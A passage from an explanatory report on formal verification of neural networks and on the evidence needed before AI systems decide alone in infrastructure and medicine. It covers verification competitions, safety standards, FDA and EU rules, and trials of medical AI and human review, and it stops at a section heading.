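| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | False for 35, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
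| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | Not reported |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

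The last result exposed a real difference between the network and the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this difference, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The failures on the second property occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft is far away. The researchers reported that this behavior was acceptable, so the proof tool had worked but the property did not describe what the developers needed.

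Proving that a network has a certain property does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how each aircraft moves after the advice and what the network recommends next. A later study listed in the US National Science Foundation's public repository modeled the aircraft's motion and the switching between five of the 45 networks. It proved the aircraft safe in every scenario it considered, but all of those scenarios had both aircraft at the same altitude.

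### Networks that run databases and schedulers

Tan and colleagues argued that computer systems are especially suitable for such proofs. Networks inside these systems have to be small to run fast, and their inputs and outputs have clear meanings. They tried such proofs on a learned index, which predicts a record's position in storage from its key, such as a customer number.

Every prediction had to be within a set number of places of the right position. This had to hold even for keys that do not exist, because a search for customers 500 to 900 may start from a number that no customer has. Suppose the records have keys 2, 8 and 14, in positions 0, 1 and 2. If the allowed error is one place, the model must return a position between 0 and 2 for every key between 2 and 14, whether or not a record has that key.

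The Ouroboros system trains a model and passes it to a verifier. If the verifier finds a key for which the model's error is too large, Ouroboros adds that key and its correct position to the training data and retrains the model. The example used 190,000 records and a network with two layers of 16 units, which chose between ten simple linear models. On a laptop, checking the network took 4 seconds and checking the ten linear models took 7 seconds.

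The first-stage network passed immediately, but only six of the linear models met the initial limit of 100 places without retraining. Whenever a model failed after five rounds of retraining, the researchers relaxed its limit by 50. Three models passed at 150 places, and the last passed at 200 after 13 rounds. Relaxing the limit works for a database, where a search can check a few more positions, but an engineer could not keep raising a room's highest safe temperature until the network passed.

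The example was also easier than a real database, because the researchers spread the keys evenly at random. Ouroboros does not guarantee that training will produce a model that passes. A later version trained verified networks for five applications and ran the training and checking loop 2.8 times as fast on average, according to *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*.

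In *NN4SysBench*, Lin, He and colleagues assembled networks for six tasks, including database lookups, video streaming and scheduling jobs across many computers, to make such problems available to other researchers. They argue that a major reason such networks are not widely used, despite better average performance, is that developers do not know what the networks have learned and fear unexpected results. Accuracy may be another reason, since Google's decision trees for virtual machines were more accurate than its neural network.

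Some of the properties in NN4SysBench are close to ordinary safety requirements. For example, a scheduler must not start a job that needs the result of an unfinished job. Other properties compare two outputs. For example, a video player should not choose a lower picture quality when the connection improves. To check this, the researchers join two copies of the network, give one copy the better conditions and compare the results.

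Some properties must be approximated before they can be checked. A program that controls internet traffic should eventually send data faster when congestion clears, but "eventually" has no fixed limit. The researchers therefore chain several copies of the network together, one for each step, and check whether the speed has risen by the last step. In their tests, one verifier handled most of the problems in seconds, and its longest average time was 150 seconds, for a network with 25 million weights.

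Lin and colleagues had to simplify some networks because the verifiers did not support every operation in the originals. They also retrained the networks, so a proof about a retrained network does not apply to the product that inspired it. They describe many of their properties as "better-to-obey" rather than essential, and say that how to write good properties is an open question.

### What verifiers can do now

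Verification has become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the organisers run verification tools on rented servers of equal cost. For each problem, the tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and must prove the property or find an input that breaks it. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

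The table gives the best result of any one tool on five sets of problems.

| Set of problems | Problems | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Electricity flows in a power grid | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Image recognition, chosen to be difficult | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

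Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in under two minutes each, although Reluplex had taken hours or days on some of them. The power-grid result is more relevant to infrastructure. Grid operators repeatedly run a large calculation to decide how much each power station should produce, and a network can estimate the answer. The verifiers checked whether small changes in demand could make the estimate break the grid's limits by more than an allowed amount, for example by overloading a line. But these changes in demand do not exactly match physical laws, as the test's designers acknowledge, so the proofs are not yet evidence about a working grid.

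The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main contest, or 94%. This overstates what a company could expect with its own network, because participants voted on which problem sets to include, and the contest used sets from earlier years that developers already knew. A simple tool entered as a baseline solved 46%.

Many of the networks are also much smaller than those in commercial products. The contest's vision transformers, a modern type of image network, have only two or three layers and under 80,000 weights, because full-sized ones are hard to verify. They correctly classify only about 60% of images in a standard ten-category test. The pneumonia networks from 2018 had about 7 million weights, and the language models behind AI agents are far larger. The contest does include an image network with 138 million weights, but some of the properties it must satisfy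 only involve changes to a single pixel.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One of the contest's image networks identified 83.5% of test images correctly. The best verifier could guarantee a correct answer for only 66.0% of them when each pixel's brightness may change by up to about 0.8% of the full range. A similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large identified only 57.2% of images correctly, and its guaranteed share was 35.5%.

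### What a proof leaves out

Many properties in the contest concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the answer, but a robust answer can still be wrong. A pneumonia network that relied on the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray could easily pass such a test, because slightly changing the brightness leaves the marker visible. To rule out this shortcut, a developer would have to think of it and then specify that moving or removing the marker must not affect the result.

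A proof may also cover only part of a system. One set of problems in the contest concerns small networks that screen messages for a chatbot, including requests for medical advice. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that classifies the list. The verifiers disproved 662 of the 1,080 properties for these small networks. A successful proof would not show that the language model had converted every dangerous sentence into numbers within the checked range.

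Another gap arises because most proofs treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A network performs millions of such steps, and a different processor or software version may perform them in another order. If an output is very close to a safety limit, rounding can put it on the wrong side.

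Verifiers also round numbers, because exact arithmetic is much slower. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this check increased confidence but did not guarantee a correct proof. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, is designed to account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

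The contest's organisers had to change their rules because of rounding. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to stay exactly within the limits. If its output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received points, but the organisers did not use the result against a competitor's proof. They also fixed the software version, which made the results repeatable but does not show what would happen on a different computer.

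The verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers awarded 10 points for each right result and deducted 150 for each wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result. The winner gave one, and another tool gave 955, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. The second-placed tool gave none, although its developers had created it in two months, largely by instructing an AI coding assistant. A company could reduce this risk by requiring the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

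Because of these gaps, a proof does not guarantee that the system is safe, but it is still better evidence than a test score for the property it covers. Infrastructure operators are better placed than hospitals to use such proofs because they can often state a limit in numbers, such as the highest safe temperature or the most power a line can carry.

### What standards and authorities allow

IEC 61508 predates the widespread use of deep learning, and its 2010 edition has no method for approving a neural network. It mentions artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults, and advises against this at all but the lowest safety level. The warning covers only that use, so an operator can still let a network adjust the cooling for efficiency and assign safety to a separate system that activates at a fixed temperature. The safety system must meet the standard, and the engineers must show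 that the network cannot interfere with it.

ISO and IEC, which publish many international industrial standards, addressed AI more directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. It classifies uses of AI partly by how much the AI influences safety. It also considers whether existing safety methods are enough for the technology, additional measures are needed, or no adequate methods are known. Existing methods may be enough for a short, readable model, but a deep network will usually need at least additional measures, such as monitoring or a backup. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have since worked on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to include requirements.

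Government cybersecurity agencies have concentrated on operational technology, the computers and controls that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber agency and partners in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. In this voluntary guidance, the agencies accept that AI can be useful in operational technology, but advise operators to understand its risks, decide whether a particular use is justified, test it, and keep human oversight and a way to fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

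The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's introductory text gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A network that only reduces a power company's costs may not count as a safety component. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep records, show suitable accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act permits neural networks on these terms and sets no numerical failure rate.

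Aviation has gone furthest in replacing the certification evidence that neural networks lack. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a process called learning assurance. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the model may operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify both the training process and the finished model. EASA has also studied formal verification with Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker.

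EASA's paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more advanced automation for later. It also covers only models that stop learning before approval. An airline that later retrained a model on new flight data could not assume that the evidence for the old version still applied.

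## What must be shown before a medical network may decide alone?

Regulators have no single test that a medical network must pass before it may decide alone. In the US, companies can sell most AI devices after showing that the device resembles one already on the market, often without a trial on new patients. Systems that act without a clinician have generally faced closer checks. The network that screens for diabetic eye disease went through a trial at ten clinics first, and doctors in Utah were still approving every AI prescription renewal in October 2026. For generative AI, the FDA has suggested, but not adopted as policy, an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. The European Union's extra duties for AI in medical devices start in August 2028.

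### Three routes to the US market

The evidence a company needs depends first on the route it takes through the FDA.

| Route | Type of device | What the company must show | Clinical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to a device already on sale | That it is "substantially equivalent" to that device | Often none on new patients |
| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | That it is reasonably safe and effective under rules the FDA sets for that type | Usually some |
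| Premarket approval | Highest risk, such as devices that keep a patient alive | That it is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence | Usually a trial |

In the United States, nearly all AI medical devices take the 510(k) route. The company must show that its product has the same intended use as an existing device it chooses, called the predicate, and is as safe and effective. The technology can differ if the differences do not raise new kinds of safety questions. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images with known diagnoses.

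Such a test may be enough for a new version of a program that sharpens images. But small losses could add up if each new device used the previous one as its predicate. If the FDA accepted a drop of two percentage points in sensitivity each time, the fifth successor to a device with 90% sensitivity could have only 80%. Tests on stored images can also miss practical problems, such as the bright rooms in the Thai eye clinics.

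A company cannot simply use an advisory tool as the predicate for one that replaces the doctor, because the two have different intended uses. The developers of IDx-DR, an eye-screening network that makes a diagnostic decision alone, had no suitable predicate, so they took the De Novo route. The FDA authorised the network in April 2018 and required makers of later devices of the same type to supply clinical performance data, test whether staff can use the device correctly and provide training. A rival, EyeArt, could then use the 510(k) similarity route in 2020, but its maker still needed clinical evidence because the FDA's rules required it.

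### What the recalls show

The 182 recalls that researchers linked to 60 AI devices come from a study in JAMA Health Forum. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall records for 950 AI devices in November 2024. They counted each pairing of a recall with a device, so a single recall that covered five devices counted five times. The main causes, as the manufacturers gave them, were:

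| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of a function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

These categories do not separate errors by the model from those caused by a worn sensor or a bug in the display.

Although 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, few devices were recalled that early. Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices went a year without a recall, 93.5% went three years and 91.8% went five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in the first year, compared with about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. These estimates account for many devices being new, so they are better evidence that problems tend to appear early than the 43% alone.

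Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices, after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If 3% of validated devices were recalled, for example, this ratio would mean recalls for about 8% of the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.7, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The study provides weaker support for prospective trials, which test a device on patients recruited for the purpose. Among recalled devices, those tested in such trials averaged 2.0 recalls, and those tested on existing data averaged 1.9. Those with no reported validation averaged 3.4, but recall counts varied so widely that a few products with many recalls may have raised the average.

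The FDA's public summary of a device may also leave out tests that the company ran. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly. The companies' products may also be more widely used, giving customers more chances to find faults.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a less certain link. Of the 903 devices it followed, 43 had been recalled by August 2024. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference and a slightly lower rate. Half of the recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, so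 a faulty device can remain in use for over a year.

A recall shows that a company had to correct or withdraw a product. The correction may be a software update or a new warning label, and the fault may not have injured anyone. The lack of a recall is also weak evidence of safety. If a network misses a tumour and no doctor checks the scan, the manufacturer may never receive a complaint. Autonomous devices could have fewer reported errors because fewer people can notice them.

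Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective testing, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. Tinglong Dai, who led the research, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because the 510(k) route does not require them. He suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the company had no public clinical data or other proof that the device worked in practice. Expiring clearances would let useful devices reach patients sooner than required trials would, but the first patients would use devices with less evidence that they work.

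### The trial behind IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy that is worse than mild, the stage at which a patient should see an eye specialist. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that made it, and his colleagues tested it in 2018 on patients at ten US primary care clinics. Clinic staff photographed the patients' retinas after a short training course. The researchers finalized the software and set the performance targets before the trial began.

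Professional photographers also took more detailed photographs and scans of the patients' retinas. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded these without seeing the network's output. Their grades gave the trial a stronger reference than a doctor's opinion of the ordinary photographs given to the network.

Of the 900 patients who enrolled, 819 had both a specialist grade and a result from the network:

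| | Specialists found the disease | Specialists did not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Network referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Network did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 |

The sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198), against a target of 85%, and the specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621), against a target of 82.5%. With only 198 cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82% to 91%, so the trial does not rule out a figure slightly below the target. The network could grade the photographs of about 96% of patients.

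The researchers deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, who were more likely to have the disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give these results for every 1,000 patients:

- The network would refer 87 of the 100 patients with the disease and miss 13.
- It would also refer about 95 of the 900 patients without the disease.

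An eye specialist would examine everyone in the referred group, so the false alarms would take up time and cause worry but would not lead directly to treatment. The 13 missed patients would be told to have another test in a year. Diabetic retinopathy usually develops slowly, so the repeat test gives a second chance to find it. The same error rate would be much harder to accept in a test for stroke.

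The FDA limited the product to this setting. The product is for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, and clinics must use a specified camera. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss need a specialist instead. Pregnant women do too, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. The trial tested how well the network detected disease, but not whether patients screened with it kept more of their sight.

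### Reporting normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022. It reports an X-ray as normal only when it is highly confident that nothing is wrong.

Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink in 2023 on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had classed 1,100 as abnormal and 429 as normal. ChestLink recognised 1,090 of the abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed only one of the 617 with critical findings. This caution meant it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. Its automatic reports would have saved radiologists about 8% of their work on these images.

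The software would have reported 130 X-rays as normal, but ten of them were abnormal, so about one in 13 of these reports would have been wrong. The error rate is this high, despite the software's high sensitivity, because 72% of all the X-rays were abnormal. If only 20% had been abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced fewer than one wrong report in 100. Automatic reporting is therefore safer in a clinic where most patients are healthy, and it also saves more work there.

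The radiologists who first reported the X-rays in the Danish hospitals mentioned the abnormality in only 72% of abnormal cases. Some may have left out old or unimportant findings, but the result is still a reason for hospitals to judge such software against actual practice as well as against a perfect reader. The study used stored images and did not follow patients who had received automatic reports.

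### Utah's prescription renewals

Testing an AI on existing patients works differently when the AI carries out a transaction, such as renewing a prescription. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, says the programme could help patients who have trouble finding or paying for a doctor.

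The patient proves their identity and location, and the system checks the old prescription and asks about side effects and changes in health. It can renew about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. If the answers conflict or suggest a problem with the medicine, it passes the case to a doctor.

The law normally reserves prescription renewals for licensed professionals. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that the FDA had earlier said the matter was outside its authority. Doctronic therefore did not have to complete a federal trial before launch, and the state is collecting much of the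 evidence while patients use the system.

In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of drugs can move to the second phase after 250 renewals in that group, if the state agrees. The AI can then send renewals directly to pharmacists, who can refer doubtful ones to a doctor. Doctors check the renewals afterwards. Healthesystems reports that the contract requires them to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check a 10% sample.

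Results from the first five months appeared in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, these rates work out as follows.

| | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
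|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

The 87 unnecessary referrals took up doctors' time. The other 65 cases matter more for safety because, in each, the first doctor wanted more information before renewing the drug, and the patient would have received it without that review.

Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer comparison would also have second doctors review some renewals that the first had approved. Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which offers some support for the AI.

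Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, though the state has started an independent evaluation. The sample was also small for detecting rare, serious errors. If doctors found none in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

By about the third month, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the system. The state judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed, but it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

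In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement late and calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Utah kept the pilot running but set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the pilot. One of them, flecainide, treats irregular heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones.

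Doctors in the pilot were still approving every prescription renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The AI therefore does not yet decide alone, although headlines have often described the pilot that way.

Utah has set stricter numerical targets for another company, Legion Health. Its AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short if both companies count agreement the same way.

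A third company, Nolla Health, began offering AI prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026. Its system can start a treatment, but only with one of eight creams, gels or similar skin products. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions first and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, doctors need to check only a 10% sample each month.

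A weekly check may come after a patient has started the treatment. This delay is easier to accept for a cream that may cause redness than for a heart drug, since the patient can usually stop the cream without lasting harm. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practising alone would have to meet very high standards, and that he did not think it could.

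### What the exceptions have in common

Each system has a much narrower job than the doctor whose work it takes over.

| System | Decision | Evidence before it acts alone | When a person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Refer the patient or repeat the test in a year | Prospective trial in ordinary clinics | The network finds disease or cannot grade the photograph |
| ChestLink | Report an X-ray as normal | Tests on images with known findings | The software is not confident that the X-ray is normal |
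| Doctronic | Renew an existing prescription | Doctors' review of at least 250 renewals in a drug group | Answers conflict or suggest a possible problem |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe a skin treatment for acne | Doctors' review of the first 100 patients | The patient is pregnant, under 18 or has severe acne, among other reasons |

The narrow task makes a useful trial possible. Researchers can compare "refer" or "do not refer" with a specialist's grade, but they would need a far larger set of cases to test an AI doctor that could give any advice about any illness. The narrow task also lets developers choose which kind of mistake the system makes more often. ChestLink sends many normal X-rays to radiologists so that it misses few abnormal ones, and Doctronic's system often refers cases that doctors consider safe.

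These routes to a human still depend on the AI detecting that a case needs one. LumineticsCore cannot refer a patient whose disease it has missed, and a wrong answer in a patient's medical history can make an unsuitable renewal look routine. Trials and later checks therefore need to include cases the system classified as safe, as well as those it passed to a doctor.

The evidence also differs in strength. Only LumineticsCore had a prospective trial in which independent specialists used a more detailed examination to judge every patient. Utah compares the AI mainly with doctors who see the information the AI collected. If the AI fails to ask about a relevant symptom, the reviewing doctor may not know to ask either, and agreement between them will not reveal the mistake.

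### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

A generative system can produce so many different answers that its maker cannot list and test them all. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA considers how to test such devices and grades them by autonomy and possible harm.

The paper suggests a "competency assessment" inspired by how doctors train and qualify. According to the National Law Review (2026), the company first tests the device on standard sets of problems, then confirms its performance in real or simulated clinical work. Medical graduates similarly pass exams and work under supervision before practising alone, even though nobody has tested them on every possible patient.

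The comparison has limits because people who pass a medical examination usually share basic abilities that it does not test, while an AI model may answer correctly by using a shortcut, as some did in Microsoft's tests on medical images. Tests with simulated patients may also be too easy. The chatbots in the British trial did much worse when working with members of the public than when given complete written descriptions, and only a test with actual users would expose that gap.

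Generative systems can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a device gives dangerous advice on one case in 5% of attempts. Testing that case 20 times would give a 64% chance of seeing the error at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company would need to test it 59 times to raise that chance to 95%.

The paper therefore considers more monitoring after release, including monitoring of the foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company may have built. If that company updates its model, the medical device's answers could change even though the device's maker has changed nothing. The maker would then have tested a different system from the one in use. Monitoring could detect such a change, but only if hospitals had a consistent way to check their AI tools, which ECRI said they lacked.

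The FDA (2026) asked for comments on risk, testing and monitoring, and set a deadline of 19 October. It received more than 500, with competing advice on how to regulate the technology, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

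A central choice for the FDA is how much evidence to require before a device is released and how much to collect by monitoring it afterward. Early release could help patients who cannot easily see a doctor, but monitoring detects harmful errors only after the device has made them. Early release is therefore easier to justify when someone can reverse a mistake before it does lasting harm. The paper does not commit the FDA to either approach, and companies must still follow the existing regulatory routes.

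### The European Union's position

Companies selling medical AI in the European Union must already meet the Medical Device Regulation, which requires stricter checks as the possible harm increases. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check devices. The company must also provide a clinical evaluation, but this does not always require a new trial.

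The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems come on top of this. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these duties, with different dates for different kinds of system:

- 2 December 2027 applies to uses on the Act's own list, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency.
- 2 August 2028 applies to AI covered by existing product-safety laws, including the Medical Device Regulation.

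The second date is the main one for medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply during the delay, so a company still cannot sell an untested diagnostic network.

The AI Act requires human oversight suited to a system's risk, autonomy and use, and people must be able to disregard the system's output or stop it when appropriate. The Act does not require a doctor to approve every output. A hospital using ChestLink might provide this oversight by checking a sample of automatic reports and switching the software off if errors increase. Such checks could protect later patients, but they would help a patient with a missed tumour only if her X-ray was in the sample.

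## Does a human check make a neural network safer?

A human check makes a neural network safer only if the reviewer corrects more mistakes than they add. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists working with a neural network found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without one, and did 44% fewer readings. But in experiments, doctors often accepted wrong advice from software, and in one trial a language model working alone scored higher than the doctors who could consult it. A compulsory check can also delay care or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Defenders of compulsory checks reply that a network that does well on average can still fail on unfamiliar cases, everywhere it is used at the same time.

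### When a check helps

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer then looks at every answer and can change it. The following invented numbers compare three reviewers.

| | Careful reviewer | Trusting reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's errors | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 10 | 2 | 60 |
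| Right answers after the check | 970 | 953 | 920 |

The sceptical reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one, but the hospital would get more right answers by leaving the network unchecked. The trusting reviewer does little harm and little good. In general, a check raises accuracy when:

share of errors corrected / share of right answers spoiled > number of right answers / number of errors

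Here the right-hand side is 950/50, or 19. The sceptical reviewer corrects 60% of the errors and spoils 6.3% of the right answers, a ratio of only 9.5.

A more accurate network is harder for a reviewer to improve. If the network got 990 of 1,000 cases right, the share of errors the reviewer corrected would have to be more than 99 times the share of right answers the reviewer spoiled for the check to reduce errors overall. The careful reviewer, still correcting 60% of errors and spoiling about 1% of right answers, would correct 6 errors and spoil about 10 right answers. A check that helped with an old version of a hospital's software could therefore do slight harm with a better new version.

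The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If the 30 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 60 spoiled answers each led only to an extra scan, the sceptical reviewer would be worth having.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task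 can also tell when the AI is wrong.

The experiments covered many tasks besides medicine, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor predictor of results at any particular hospital. It does reveal a common mistake in arguments about human checks, which is to treat evidence that software helps doctors as evidence that doctors improve on the software. Most medical trials test only whether the software helps doctors.

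### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to either this double reading or screening with a neural network. The network gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

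*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

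| | Two radiologists | Network with one or two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 93 | 82 |

The share of cancers detected by screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as they had set out to do, but they did not establish that interval cancers fell.

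Screening with the network found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Twenty-three of the extra 76 were in situ cancers, which had not spread into the surrounding tissue. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors using AI, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

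At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists added to the network's performance. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing radiologists. However, the results support using the network instead of a second radiologist for most women. Many Swedish regions have started using this method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

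Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing a network without a radiologist. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, one radiologist and the network found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the network alone found 2% fewer. Statistically, both were no worse than two radiologists. However, the network was alone only for the first reading, and radiologists then met to discuss the examinations it had flagged. Without radiologists in the first reading, nobody would have checked the examinations that the network cleared, but in the trial two radiologists read those too.

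### When doctors follow wrong advice

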